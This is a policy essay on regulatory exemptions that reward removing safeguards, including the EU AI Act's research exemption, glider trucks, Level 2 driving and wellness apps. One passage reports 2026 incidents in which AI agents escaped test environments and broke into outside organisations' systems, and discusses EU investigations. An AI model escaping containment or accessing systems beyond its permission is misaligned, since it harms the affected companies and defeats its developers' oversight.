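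Other pressures favour fixing the fault. Rejected applicants can sue for discrimination whether or not the AI Act applies, and large employers may insist on software that meets the new standard. Many products run on a general-purpose model hosted by another company, which may withdraw that model within a few years, so their providers can't keep the design unchanged for long. The exemption will probably last longest for software that runs on its owner's computers.

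Some older systems deserve lighter treatment. Users of a scoring formula with twelve inputs and ten years of results have had time to find its faults, and the formula can't start using new tools on its own. A new system may be riskier even if its assessment found no problems. These are reasons to exempt simple systems with good records. A cutoff date is a poor way to identify them, because it would also exempt a poorly tested agent released in November 2027.

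### Old power plants

American air-pollution law has used the same kind of exemption for half a century. The Clean Air Act of 1970 set emission standards for new industrial plants and left most existing ones to the states. In 1977 Congress added new source review, which requires a permit, and usually modern pollution controls, for any large new plant. An existing plant needs the review only if its owner makes a change, other than routine maintenance, that significantly increases its emissions.

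Many of the exempt plants ran for a long time. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2012 that generating units opened in or before 1978 still produced 45% of the electricity and 75% of the sulphur dioxide from American fossil-fuel plants in 2010. For the same amount of electricity, they emitted about 3.6 times as much sulphur dioxide and 2.1 times as much nitrogen oxide as newer units.

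The exemption accounts for only part of this. Nearly all the electricity from the older units came from coal, whereas many newer units burned gas, which contains very little sulphur. Owners also had good reasons to keep plants they had already paid for. Randy Nelson, Tom Tietenberg and Michael Donihue's *Differential Environmental Regulation* (1993) used data on 44 private electric utilities from 1969 to 1983 to isolate the effect of regulation. It found that stricter rules for new plants had raised the average age of the utilities' equipment, but did not find that this had raised emissions.

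*The Unintended Disincentive in the Clean Air Act* (John List, Daniel Millimet and Warren McHone, 2004) found that new source review had discouraged New York manufacturers from modifying their plants in the 1980s and had done little to speed up the closure of dirty ones. *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (James Bushnell and Catherine Wolfram, 2012) examined coal plants after the government began to enforce the review more strictly in the late 1990s. It found that owners whose plants had the most to lose cut their capital spending, but it found no clear effect on fuel efficiency or emissions.

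There is therefore fairly good evidence that owners put off changes to keep the exemption, but weaker evidence that the delay made the air dirtier. Some of the postponed projects might have kept old plants running longer or harder. Suppose an upgrade cuts a plant's pollution per unit of electricity by 5% and makes the plant cheaper to run, so its owner runs it 10% more. Annual emissions rise by 4.5% (0.95 × 1.10 = 1.045). For a plant that emits 20,000 tons of sulphur dioxide a year, that is another 900 tons, far above the 40-ton increase that counts as significant. The review would discourage this upgrade, and whether that is good for the public depends on which plants would otherwise have generated the extra electricity.

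New source review depends on whether emissions rise, so a coal plant owner who only installs a filter doesn't normally trigger it. The EU's phrase "significant changes in their designs" doesn't distinguish between changes that make a system safer and changes that make it riskier. A company that wants to fix its recruitment software is therefore in a worse position than the plant owner.

### Old engines in new trucks

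An exemption can also depend on the age of a component. In the United States, a "glider" is a new truck body sold without an engine. The buyer or a specialist assembler installs a rebuilt diesel engine, often one designed before 2002. The practice began as a way to reuse good engines from wrecked trucks, and for years the EPA held the old engine only to the standards of the year it was first made.

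By 2010 a new diesel truck needed a particulate filter and a system to remove nitrogen oxides from its exhaust. Gliders needed neither, and were cheaper to buy and simpler to maintain. The EPA estimated that glider sales rose from a few hundred a year around 2010 to more than 10,000 in 2015. Most of the growth probably came from buyers who wanted to avoid the new equipment, since wrecked trucks had not become twenty times as common.

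In 2017 the EPA's laboratory tested two recent gliders and compared them with conventional trucks from 2014 and 2015:

| Driving conditions | Nitrogen oxides from the gliders | Soot and other particles from the gliders |
|---|---|---|
| Steady highway driving | About 43 times as much | About 55 times as much |
| Stopping and starting | 4 to 5 times as much | 50 to 450 times as much |

Two trucks are a small sample, and the conventional trucks had pollution controls in good working order, unlike some trucks on the road. But the sample is unlikely to explain differences this large, since the old engines lacked the equipment that removes these pollutants.

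From 2018 the EPA limited small manufacturers to 300 gliders a year with engines that did not meet current standards. The cap restricted the exemption to roughly the volume of salvage work that had justified it. The agency had proposed repealing the limits in November 2017, relying partly on a Tennessee Tech University study that a glider manufacturer had paid for. The university later asked the agency to disregard the study, and the EPA never completed the repeal.

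Glider trucks meet the original test for a safeguard-removing exemption more clearly than power plants do, because the same truck doing the same work escapes a duty if its owner leaves out the filter. The AI equivalent would be a company putting an exempt scoring model from 2026 inside a new product that also interviews applicants. The EU exemption covers whole systems, so the new product would probably count as a significant change. Regulators could lose that argument if the company sold the interviewing tool separately and let customers connect the two.

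### Research that leaves the laboratory

A maker can choose a label at any time, unlike a date. The EU AI Act exempts purely scientific research, but it also has a wider exemption. In the text reproduced by the law firm Osborne Clarke, this covers any research, testing or development activity before a system or model goes on the market or into service, including a company's work on its next commercial product. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

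The wider exemption became important after AI agents broke out of tests at several companies in 2026. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google announced in September that a Gemini model had entered three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the cases raised doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape a test.

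Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers argued the research exemption puts testing outside the Act's scope. The Commission's AI Office still asked developers how they secure their models, including whether the models run in environments they can't break out of. OpenAI and Anthropic had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the office considered those documents insufficient.

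By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to people cited by Bloomberg. They said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment even though they happened during internal research (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Officially, the Commission had only requested information and was still assessing the replies.

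The text partly supports both sides. The exemption covers testing "prior to" release, so it is a stronger defence for an unreleased model than for one already on sale. An escaped agent acts in the real world, but the Act's provisions on real-world testing concern trials that a provider sets up deliberately. It would be odd if a developer that planned a supervised trial had more duties than one whose agent accidentally escaped and broke into a stranger's servers. No court has yet ruled on the question.

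A developer that removes the barriers around its test environment was already exempt, so by the test this exemption doesn't reward weak containment, although the Act may put no pressure on the developer to keep those barriers. The exemption does reward a company for continuing to label its work "development". Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the Act can apply once a company deploys a system internally, since "putting into service" includes a provider's own use. If regulators disagreed, a company could let a model write its software for a year, call the work development, and have no duties under the Act until release.

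Outside testing makes the line even harder to draw. CERRE describes developers that put unreleased models on public comparison sites, route some customers' requests to a new version, or offer private previews to selected companies. Treating all of this as real-world testing would make ordinary feedback very expensive, while treating none of it that way would let a developer serve thousands of customers and call it a preview. The Act provides a regulated way to run such trials for high-risk systems, but CERRE finds no equivalent for general-purpose models.

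The research label fits best where nobody outside the laboratory depends on the result. A university's model that sorts galaxy images, or a test for dangerous capabilities on a computer with no network connection, poses little risk to the public. Yet academics who publish their work can lose the exemption more easily than a company that keeps a much more capable model to itself. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that researchers who post their code and models alongside a paper may become liable under the Act, although the separate exemption for open-source releases would help some of them.

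### Declaring a system low-risk

Providers can also decide for themselves that a system falls outside the AI Act's high-risk class. Under Article 6(3), a system for a listed use such as recruitment is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets one of four conditions. In the law firm Cuatrecasas's summary, the system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of finished human work, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human assessment, or do preparatory work for an assessment. A system that profiles people always remains high-risk.

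Many systems that qualify are safer. A program that converts CVs into a standard layout can do less damage than one that decides who gets an interview. A provider that removes the ranking feature to qualify has made its product less capable of harm, which is what legislators wanted. Problems arise when a provider changes only the product's label. A company could rename its ranking a "preparatory summary" and keep the same order, and a busy recruiter might still read only the top ten.

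The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would make relabelling harder. Under the draft, a provider could not rely on a sentence in its terms of service that excludes high-risk uses if its examples or marketing promote those uses. A system would also count as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently rule out high-risk uses. Cuatrecasas adds that the four conditions do not apply to a component of a larger system, including an AI agent, whose combined output materially influences a decision about a person. Even the final guidelines will not be binding.

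Enforcement depends on someone checking the provider's assessment. Providers must document it, register the system in an EU database and show the assessment to authorities on request. If an authority disagrees, it can reclassify the system and require corrections. The omnibus kept registration but shortened the form, and providers no longer have to publish a summary of why they consider the system low-risk. A journalist or a rival can still see that a recruitment tool claims the exemption, but not the provider's reasons. Regulators may therefore get less outside help in choosing which of thousands of entries to examine.

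Providers benefit more directly from a different disclaimer. When one company turns another's system into a high-risk one, the original provider must share documentation, known failures and technical access with the new provider, unless it has clearly ruled out such a change. The omnibus also added fines for breaching this duty, which makes the disclaimer more valuable. For example, a developer might know that its chatbot misreads foreign qualifications. If it forbids use in recruitment and a customer ignores this, the customer becomes responsible for a high-risk system, but the developer has no duty under this article to mention the fault. The disclaimer may prevent some bad uses, but it also lets the developer withhold information that would make the remaining ones safer.

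### Cars that still need a driver

Engineers in the United States rate a car's automation on a scale from 0 to 5, depending on who is supposed to be watching the road. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while a human supervises constantly. From Level 3, the system does the driving at least some of the time. California has long required permits to test or deploy cars at Level 3 and above, though Level 2 cars need none. It has also required companies that test cars at Level 3 and above to report collisions and the occasions when the automation had to be switched off.

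In December 2016, Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without a permit, arguing that the cars did not count as autonomous because an employee sat behind the wheel. California revoked the registrations of 16 cars within about a week, and Uber moved them to Arizona, which required no permit. The California permit cost $150, so the fee can't have been why Uber didn't get one. Uber may have wanted to avoid the reports that permit holders had to file, or may have objected to asking permission on principle.

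Tesla has been more successful with a similar argument. In 2020 and 2021, it told California's regulators that the city-driving feature of its "Full Self-Driving" package was Level 2 because the driver had to supervise it. Customers could therefore use the feature on public streets without Tesla getting a permit. Federal crash reporting does cover driver assistance, but how many crashes a manufacturer learns about depends on its telemetry.

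The exemption in principle rewards care because it requires an attentive driver, but the driver may not be attentive. The federal road safety agency closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024 after analysing 467 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the car hit something even though an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The agency concluded that Tesla's system for keeping drivers engaged was too weak for what Autopilot allowed them to do. These crashes show that the supervision the exemption relies on sometimes fails. They were selected and don't give a crash rate, so they can't establish that Level 2 cars are more dangerous than driverless or ordinary cars.

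A manufacturer can weaken its driver monitoring without losing the Level 2 label, though doing so doesn't help it qualify. Simpler assistance deserves its exemption more. Automatic emergency braking, for example, intervenes briefly and gives the driver no reason to look away. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded American research group, has found that it roughly halves the rate at which cars run into the vehicle ahead.

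### Wellness apps and Woebot

American law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. The Food and Drug Administration generally does not review low-risk "general wellness" products. An app that offers to help people "manage everyday stress" can therefore be sold without review, while one that offers to treat depression needs the agency's authorisation, even though both could have the same conversation with a user.

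This boundary can discourage precautions. If a wellness chatbot screened users for depression with standard questions and referred those with high scores to a doctor, it would protect some users. But the screening also looks like diagnosis, so the company has a legal reason to leave it out. The boundary also makes clinical trials less valuable to a company that wants to keep the wellness label, because it can't advertise a finding that its chatbot reduces depression without claiming a medical purpose.

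Woebot Health took the medical route. Alison Darcy, a clinical psychologist, launched its chatbot in 2017 to teach techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, using replies that people had written in advance. In an early trial with 70 young adults, those who used Woebot for two weeks reported a larger fall in depression symptoms than those given an e-book. In 2021 the FDA gave a Woebot product for postpartum depression "breakthrough" status, which speeds up review but is not an authorisation. The company closed its app on June 30, 2025.

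Darcy told the health news site STAT that the closure was largely due to the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. She added that the agency had not worked out how to regulate the large language models behind newer chatbots. If she is right, regulation removed a careful product while less careful ones stayed on the market.

The public record supports only parts of this account. Woebot sought authorisation, never received it for a commercial product, and closed while general-purpose chatbots with no medical review remained available. But the company had offered its app for years without authorisation, so the FDA's rules did not by themselves force it to close. Free and more fluent competitors such as ChatGPT may have drawn users away. Makers of digital treatments also struggled to get insurers to pay. Pear Therapeutics had FDA authorisation for three such products and still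 went bankrupt in April 2023. Without Woebot's financial records, nobody outside the company can say how much of its trouble came from regulation.

Woebot may not have been safer than its unreviewed rivals. Because its replies were scripted, it couldn't make up a dangerous suggestion as a language model can, but it could still misunderstand users. In 2018 the BBC tested it with a message written as if by a 12-year-old who was being forced to have sex, and the app failed to recognise the message as a report of abuse. A modern language model would probably understand the message, but it might handle the next hour of conversation worse than Woebot would.

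The wellness exemption works well for apps that count breaths or play rain sounds, because these apps can do little harm even to someone seriously ill. It is a poor fit for chatbots, because people with depression will talk to one marketed as a wellness companion, and the maker's stated purpose doesn't change what they tell it or how it responds.

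## Estimating who will use an exemption and whether harm rises

An exemption that leaves careful firms competing with careless ones may still do little damage if few firms use it. Before a rule takes effect, its drafters therefore need to estimate how many actors will drop a safeguard to become exempt and how much more harm those actors will do afterwards. Even with rough numbers, they can tell whether a rule with an exemption might be worse than no rule.

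### Which developers move

An actor that would otherwise have kept a safeguard drops it to qualify for an exemption when the compliance cost it saves (D) is greater than what it loses by dropping the safeguard (L). For a developer deciding whether to publish its model's weights, L = K − P, where K is the value of keeping control of the weights and P is the gain from publishing them.

Here is an invented estimate for one developer:

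| Item | Saved | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and paperwork | €1.0 million | |
| Two-week delay to the launch | €1.4 million | |
| Customers who insist on a monitored service | | €1.5 million |
| Higher insurance premiums | | €0.3 million |
| Reputation | | €0.2 million |
| Control, such as being able to fix a flaw for every user | | €0.2 million |
| Total | €2.4 million | €2.2 million |

This developer moves, but only just. If the review took ten days instead of fourteen, it would save €2.0 million and stay.

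Developers that switch to use the exemption may not be typical. In the next example, developers of riskier models save more by avoiding a review, because reviewers would find more to fix. These developers also have fewer paying customers to lose.

| Developer | Harm without a rule | Saved by moving | Lost by moving | Moves? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 2 | €2 million | €50 million | No |
| W | 6 | €3 million | €20 million | No |
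| X | 8 | €4 million | €6 million | No |
| Y | 14 | €9 million | €5 million | Yes |
| Z | 20 | €15 million | €4 million | Yes |

The five developers average 10 units of harm, but the two that move average 17.

The developers that move to an exemption are the riskiest when compliance costs rise with risk, or when risky developers have little to lose by moving. Neither condition is certain to hold. If every developer pays the same flat fee, those that value control least will move, and some of them may have weak, harmless models. In the game that Qiu and colleagues analysed, weaker models tend towards open release even without regulation. Liability can also reverse the pattern. If victims can still sue an exempt developer, the developer with the most dangerous model has the most to lose by giving up its ability to prevent misuse.

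Some evidence of this selection comes from pollution control. After California began to cap carbon emissions in 2013, one company cut emissions at one of its largest Californian refineries by 8% over three years, while emissions at some of its largest refineries elsewhere rose by more than 10%. The Cato Institute (2022) reports that financially constrained companies shifted emissions this way, especially if they had previously invested little in cleaner technology. Moving pollution between plants a company already owns is easier than changing a business model, but the companies that did so were those for which compliance would have been hardest.

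### The break-even share

Suppose a model causes harm h0 on average when there is no rule, hR when its developer complies with the rule, and hE when its developer has dropped a safeguard to become exempt. If a share s of developers move, average harm under the rule is

(1 − s) × hR + s × hE.

This is higher than h0 when

s > (h0 − hR) / (hE − hR).

With illustrative values of 10, 6 and 14, the break-even share is 4/8, or 50%. The rule prevents 4 units of harm for each developer that stays and adds 4 for each that moves, so it raises total harm if more than half of them move. If exempt models cause 26 units of harm instead of 14, each move adds 16 units, which offsets the reduction from four developers that stay, and the break-even share falls to 4/20, or 20%.

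Developers that would have published anyway do not count towards s. If 30 of 100 developers would have published without the exemption and 44 publish with it, the exemption changed the decisions of 14. It could have changed the decisions of 70, so s is 14/70, or 20%. Counting all 44 would give 44% and make the exemption look much worse. The 30 that would have published anyway matter only if the exemption leads them to take less care.

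The formula compares the rule with having no rule, so an exemption can pass that test and still lead to more harm than a rule that covers everyone. If harm is 10 with no rule, 6 under compliance and 14 under the exemption, and 40% of developers move to the exemption, average harm is 9.2. That is slightly better than having no rule, but a rule without the exemption would have reduced harm to 6 if developers had complied rather than left the market.

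The formula also assumes that the movers would have caused average harm without the rule. If they were already riskier than average, hE will be high partly because of harm they would have caused anyway. The five developers above cause 50 units of harm in total without a rule. If the rule cuts harm by 40% at V, W and X, their total falls from 16 to 9.6. If Y and Z move but remain equally dangerous, they still cause 34, so the total for all five falls to 43.6. Adverse selection alone therefore can't make a rule worse than no rule, though it loses much of the harm reduction the rule could have achieved.

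It does leave less room for error. Total harm in this example rises above 50 if moving makes Y and Z more than 19% more harmful. If two average developers had moved instead, the rule would have prevented 12 units of harm at the other three, and the two that moved would have had to become 60% more harmful to cancel that out. A drafter who knows only the average exempt model's level of harm can't tell these cases apart, and needs to estimate how much harm each mover adds by dropping the safeguard.

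### Customers who move and new users

Customers, as well as developers, can move to exempt models. Suppose 100 equally popular models each cause 10 units of harm without a rule, 1,000 in total. Under the rule, 40 developers move to the exemption, where each model causes 14 units, while the other 60 models cause 6 each. The total is then 60 × 6 + 40 × 14 = 920. Now suppose compliance makes the regulated services more expensive, and a fifth of their use shifts to exempt models. If harm is proportional to use, this leakage raises the total to 48 × 6 + 52 × 14 = 1,016, slightly more than without the rule, even though no more developers have moved. When customers can switch, s should therefore measure the exempt share of use rather than of developers.

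Total use can change as well. If it grows by a fraction g, the break-even share becomes

(h0/(1 + g) − hR) / (hE − hR).

At values of 10, 6 and 14, a 10% increase in use lowers the break-even share from 50% to 39%, and a 10% decrease raises it to 64%. Free downloads could plausibly increase use, while higher prices at regulated services would reduce it. This formula leaves out the benefits of extra use.

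### When exempt competitors expand

Economists have studied leakage most closely in climate policy, where a state or country can regulate its own factories but not those of its neighbours. *Incomplete Environmental Regulation, Imperfect Competition, and Emissions Leakage* (Fowlie, 2009) models an industry in which a few firms each decide how much to produce, knowing that more output lowers the price. Regulated firms pay for each ton they emit, which raises their costs, so they produce less. The price then rises, and exempt firms produce more.

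Fowlie's equations imply that in a market with one regulated firm and one exempt firm, the exempt firm replaces half of the output the regulated firm gives up. If the regulated firm emits 1 ton per unit and cuts 100 units, its emissions fall by 100 tons, and the exempt firm makes 50 more units. If the exempt firm emits 1.5 tons per unit, those units add 75 tons, and total emissions still fall by 25 tons. If it emits 3 tons per unit, they add 150 tons, and total emissions rise by 50 tons. The rule increases total emissions if the exempt firm emits more than twice as much per unit as the regulated firm.

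Competition makes an exemption more likely to raise total emissions. If five of ten firms are exempt, they replace five-sixths of the output that regulated firms cut. Assuming the regulated firms all pollute equally, total emissions rise if the exempt firms emit over 20% more per unit of output. Dozens of companies can host the same open-weight model, so that part of the AI market may be closer to the ten-firm case.

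Partial coverage can also be harmless or even useful. If the exempt firms are cleaner, shifting output to them reduces pollution, and Fowlie shows that emissions can then be lower than under a rule that covers everyone. In her simulation of power stations supplying California, a carbon rule that exempted out-of-state producers cut emissions by only about a third as much as a complete rule, at more than twice the cost per ton. In an earlier version of the paper, from 2007, the reductions were about 3% under the partial rule and 9–10% under the complete one, and increases at exempt power stations cancelled 62–65% of the cuts at regulated ones.

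Fowlie's results assume that each firm's emissions per unit stay fixed and that a firm can't choose whether it is exempt. Both assumptions make sense for power stations in the short run. But an AI developer can choose to become exempt by dropping a safeguard, which makes each use of its system more dangerous, so her model omits the main problem with exemptions that reward removing safeguards. The model is more useful for estimating what customers will do once some developers are exempt. *Carbon Leakage under Incomplete Environmental Regulation* offers simple formulas for this that need only ordinary industry data, and its illustrative estimates of leakage for steel in the EU's carbon market are 25–30% or higher. An AI version would need data on how readily customers switch between monitored services and open-weight models when prices change.

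### Why a size exemption is different

*Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (Kaplow 2017) considers firms that can become exempt only by producing less. Each unit of output does some harm, which regulation reduces but does not eliminate. Compliance costs a fixed sum plus an amount for each unit. When a rule exempts firms below a certain output, the most efficient firms usually stay large and comply, those in the middle cluster at the limit, and the least efficient produce less than the limit anyway.

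A firm that shrinks to the exemption limit does more harm per unit but produces fewer units. Suppose a regulated firm makes 100 units and each does 6 worth of harm, for a total of 600. If it shrinks to 40 units that each do 10, total harm falls to 400. If it shrinks only to 80 units, at the same rate, total harm rises to 800. Clustering below a threshold therefore doesn't always mean that the exemption is failing. Kaplow finds that in some cases firms have too little incentive to shrink.

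He also shows that high compliance costs do not necessarily justify a higher exemption limit. The firms most likely to shrink when the limit rises were already almost indifferent between complying and shrinking. The profit they lose by producing less offsets what they save on compliance, so the direct effect on society is the change in harm. Raising the limit also lets small exempt firms grow, which may or may not be worth the extra harm.

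A size threshold for AI can work in a similar way if developers avoid it by training smaller, less capable models. But a developer that publishes its weights to qualify for an exemption doesn't have to make its model smaller, and people may use the model more because it is free. Evidence that small-firm exemptions are tolerable is therefore only weak evidence that exemptions that depend on dropping a safeguard are tolerable too.

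### Weak duties on downstream firms

A rule can reduce safety even if no developer moves into an exemption. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses the same two players as the openness game, a generalist that builds a model and a specialist that adapts it. A regulator sets a minimum level of safety for the specialist's product but places no duty on the generalist. An exemption for developers that publish their models could have the same structure if companies that build products on those models still had duties.

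In the simplest version, safety is the product's only feature, and revenue equals its safety level. Each player pays the square of the amount of safety it adds. If they split the revenue equally, the equations give these results for a minimum of 0.49:

| | No rule | Minimum of 0.49 for the specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Safety the generalist adds | 0.25 | 0 |
| Safety the specialist adds | 0.25 | 0.49 |
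| Safety of the product | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Generalist's profit | 0.188 | 0.245 |
| Specialist's profit | 0.188 | 0.005 |

Without a rule, the generalist invests in safety because a safer product earns more. With the rule, it can invest nothing and rely on the specialist to reach 0.49, since the specialist would otherwise have nothing to sell. The specialist complies because it still makes a tiny profit. The product is slightly less safe than it would be without the rule, and the generalist is better off.

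The effect can be larger than in this example. With the same equal split, a minimum of 0.38 would lower safety from 0.50 to 0.38. A minimum below 0.375 has no effect because the generalist would rather keep investing, and one above 0.50 makes the product safer. Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both players get a share of the revenue, some weak minimum backfires. They also simulated 49,686 games in which the players could invest in performance as well as safety. The minimum again backfired when it was just below the unregulated safety level and applied mainly to the specialist.

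Regulating both players can reverse the result. If the generalist must bring safety to 0.5 and the specialist must bring it to 1, safety doubles and each player's profit rises to 0.25. Without a rule, both would have liked to invest more, but neither could trust the other to do so.

Several assumptions limit how useful the model is to a drafter. It treats safety as a single number that everyone can measure, and assumes that nobody breaks the rule. It also assumes that customers will pay for safety, which is plausible for a medical chatbot that gives fewer wrong answers, but less so for precautions that protect strangers from a customer's misuse. If a generalist would not have taken such precautions anyway, a weak rule can't lead it to cut them. But it may be too optimistic to assume, as the model does, that the specialist can make up for whatever the generalist leaves out. A small firm that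 adapts an AI model may be unable to remove dangerous knowledge that the original developer left in the training data.

### How to measure the response

Once a rule is in force, bunching at a threshold is often the easiest response to detect. Ito and Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, looked for it in Japan, where fuel-economy targets fell in steps as cars got heavier. Under the older rules, a car just below 1,520 kilograms counted towards its maker's average with a target of 13 kilometres per litre, while one at 1,520 had a target of 10.5. A carmaker could therefore ease its target by adding a few kilograms to a car, which made the car burn more fuel.

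Ito and Sallee measured the effect in four steps:

1. They sorted car models into bands 10 kilograms wide.
2. They fitted a smooth curve to the number of models in each band, leaving out the bands where the target changed.
3. They compared the actual number of models at each of those weights with the number the curve predicted.
4. They adjusted the curve so that the extra models at each threshold came from the lighter cars just below it.

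The data for 2001–2008 contained about 389 models weighing 1,520 kilograms, while the adjusted curve predicted about 104. When the government moved the thresholds in 2009, the clusters moved with them, so it is very unlikely that carmakers just happened to prefer those weights. Ito and Sallee estimated that carmakers had made about 10% of models heavier, by 110 kilograms on average. Heavier cars are more dangerous to people outside them. By a rough calculation, the extra weight would cause about 100 more deaths over the lifetime of each year's new cars.

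Publishing weights leaves no such clusters, but a before-and-after comparison can detect a response if there is a suitable control group. Suppose that after a rule exempts open-weight models, the share of highly capable models with open weights rises from 40% to 60%, while the share among weaker models, which the rule never covered, rises from 40% to 55%. Then 15 points of the 20-point increase among highly capable models probably have another cause, such as competition from Chinese open-weight models, and the best estimate of the rule's effect is the remaining 5 points. This assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, which a researcher can partly check by comparing them over several earlier years.

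Following individual products is better still. In 2009 Japan introduced a subsidy for each car model that met the new fuel-economy target for its weight. A manufacturer could qualify by improving a car's fuel economy, adding weight, or both. Ito and Sallee compared cars sold in 2008 with those sold in 2012 to see which changes manufacturers had made (High, 2018, *Size-based standards incentivize automakers to increase size of cars, study finds*). An AI regulator could likewise compare successive versions of a model, recording how long the developer tested each one and whether it published the weights.

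Entry and exit can distort all these comparisons. Suppose four regulated developers cause 4, 6, 10 and 20 units of harm, an average of 10. If the developer causing 20 units leaves the market, the average falls to 6.7 although nobody has become more careful. If it becomes exempt instead, the regulated average falls by the same amount but total harm does not fall. A regulator that collects data only from the companies it regulates would see the same improvement in both cases. Exit can be beneficial, however. Kaplow cites research on American chlorine manufacturers which found that regulation reduced pollution mainly by driving out those with the dirtiest technology.

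### What AI data can show

Epoch AI publishes the most useful public dataset for studying thresholds, which covers more than 3,200 AI systems and includes estimates of training computation, cost and hardware. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* data estimates how much computing power leading developers use for research, training and serving customers. Researchers can use these sources to estimate how many models are near a compute threshold and to see whether a developer is growing.

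The estimates are too imprecise for a test like the Japanese one. Carmakers report weights accurate to 10 kilograms. When an AI developer reports no details about training, Epoch AI infers the computation from the model's benchmark scores. If such an estimate could be off by half, a model listed at 9 × 10^25 operations could be above or below the 10^26 threshold. The developers most likely avoiding a threshold also have a reason not to publish the exact figure.

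There are also very few models. The first one that Epoch AI estimated to have used over 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, and Epoch projected around 30 such models by the start of 2027. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. By comparison, Ito and Sallee had data on between 1,100 and 1,700 versions of cars for each year. If two AI models would be expected just below the threshold by chance, finding four would be double the expected number, but chance alone would produce four or more about one time in seven.

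Developers can also avoid a compute threshold without appearing just below it. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes four techniques identified in an earlier paper by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more computation when the model answers questions. None of the threshold rules it reviewed attaches a duty to the computation used in answering questions. A developer using these techniques might train a model with far fewer than 10^26 operations, and a researcher looking for bunching just below the threshold would miss the avoidance.

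Spending thresholds are even harder to study. The FRONTIER Act's July text counted spending on security and evaluation, but outsiders rarely know how much a private company spends on either. Epoch AI's chip estimates do not separate safety testing from other research. Developers are also disclosing less about computation. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* gave them an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, and found them most secretive about training data, training computation, and the use and effects of their models. The index had added questions and companies, so greater secrecy may explain only part of the fall.

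The lack of data on use makes hE the hardest number to estimate, especially for models that people run on their own computers. A drafter can instead work backwards, by choosing a plausible share of movers and calculating how harmful exempt models would have to be for the rule to backfire:

hE > hR + (h0 − hR)/s.

With h0 at 10 and hR at 6, an exempt share of 10% raises average harm above the unregulated level only if exempt models cause more than 46 units of harm each, nearly five times the unregulated average. At a share of 30%, the threshold is about 19, or twice the average. With so few developers in the market, one company's decision could raise the share from 10% to 30%. A fivefold increase in harm from dropping one safeguard may be hard to believe for everyday harms such as spam. It is more plausible for a model that can help with a catastrophic attack, if monitoring would have stopped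 most attempts and publishing the model makes monitoring impossible.

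## How to repair such an exemption

A drafter who expects an exemption to cause harm can usually repair it without abolishing it. Some repairs change a few words in a definition, while others create new duties or new protection from lawsuits. The smaller repairs are worth trying first, because every change to a rule gives companies something new to work around.

### Leave safety work out of the measured size

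If a threshold counts a safeguard, the simplest repair is to stop counting it, as the ultralight rule does with parachutes. American truck law does this with a better check. Trucks that idle overnight waste fuel and pollute the air, so many carry a small auxiliary unit that runs the heating and cooling while the engine is off. The unit's weight would force a truck near the legal limit to carry less cargo, so federal law permits up to 550 extra pounds for it. The operator has to prove what the unit weighs and that it works.

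Inspectors can't tell safety work from ordinary engineering as easily as they can weigh a machine, so this repair fails if companies relabel ordinary spending as safety work. Checking the labels also takes regulators some effort. A drafter can avoid the problem by choosing a measure that doesn't count safety work in the first place. In June 2026 the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act circulated a draft that defined large developers as those with revenue above $500 million, as Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call. But a revenue threshold misses well-funded laboratories that sell little.

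### Return the riskiest cases to the rule

One repair is to withdraw the exemption for the riskiest cases, as the EU does for open-weight models that pose systemic risk. This changes nothing for hobbyists and small projects, but someone has to identify the riskiest cases, and the line around them becomes a new threshold where obligations jump.

A carve-back that relies on a regulator's discretion can fail because the regulator doesn't use it. The Federal Reserve could have applied stricter standards to banks of Silicon Valley Bank's size, but chose lighter rules for most of them. An automatic trigger avoids this problem but goes out of date, so the EU's combination of a trigger and a power to designate other models is safer than either alone. If a trigger is based on test results, a developer can stay exempt by choosing easy tests.

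### Put the duty before the step that ends control

When a duty lapses because the actor can no longer perform it, a drafter can often move the duty to an earlier date, when the actor still can. A 2001 EU directive does this for genetically modified organisms, which can multiply and spread once outdoors. Anyone who wants to release one must first submit an environmental risk assessment and obtain consent.

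The directive also shows a downside this repair can have. For most of the time since, EU farmers have grown only one genetically modified crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize. Public opposition and national bans explain much of that, but the consent requirement also let opponents block each crop. A similar requirement for AI models could in effect ban open release, even if nobody intended that.

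The U.S. House of Representatives' July text of the FRONTIER Act has a weaker version. A developer must publish a report on a new model "before, or concurrently with" its deployment, so it could post the report and the weights in the same minute. According to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office, the bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Such an order could not recall published weights, so officials might learn of a danger just as they lost the power to act on it. Requiring the report 30 days earlier would fix this but delay deployment by a month.

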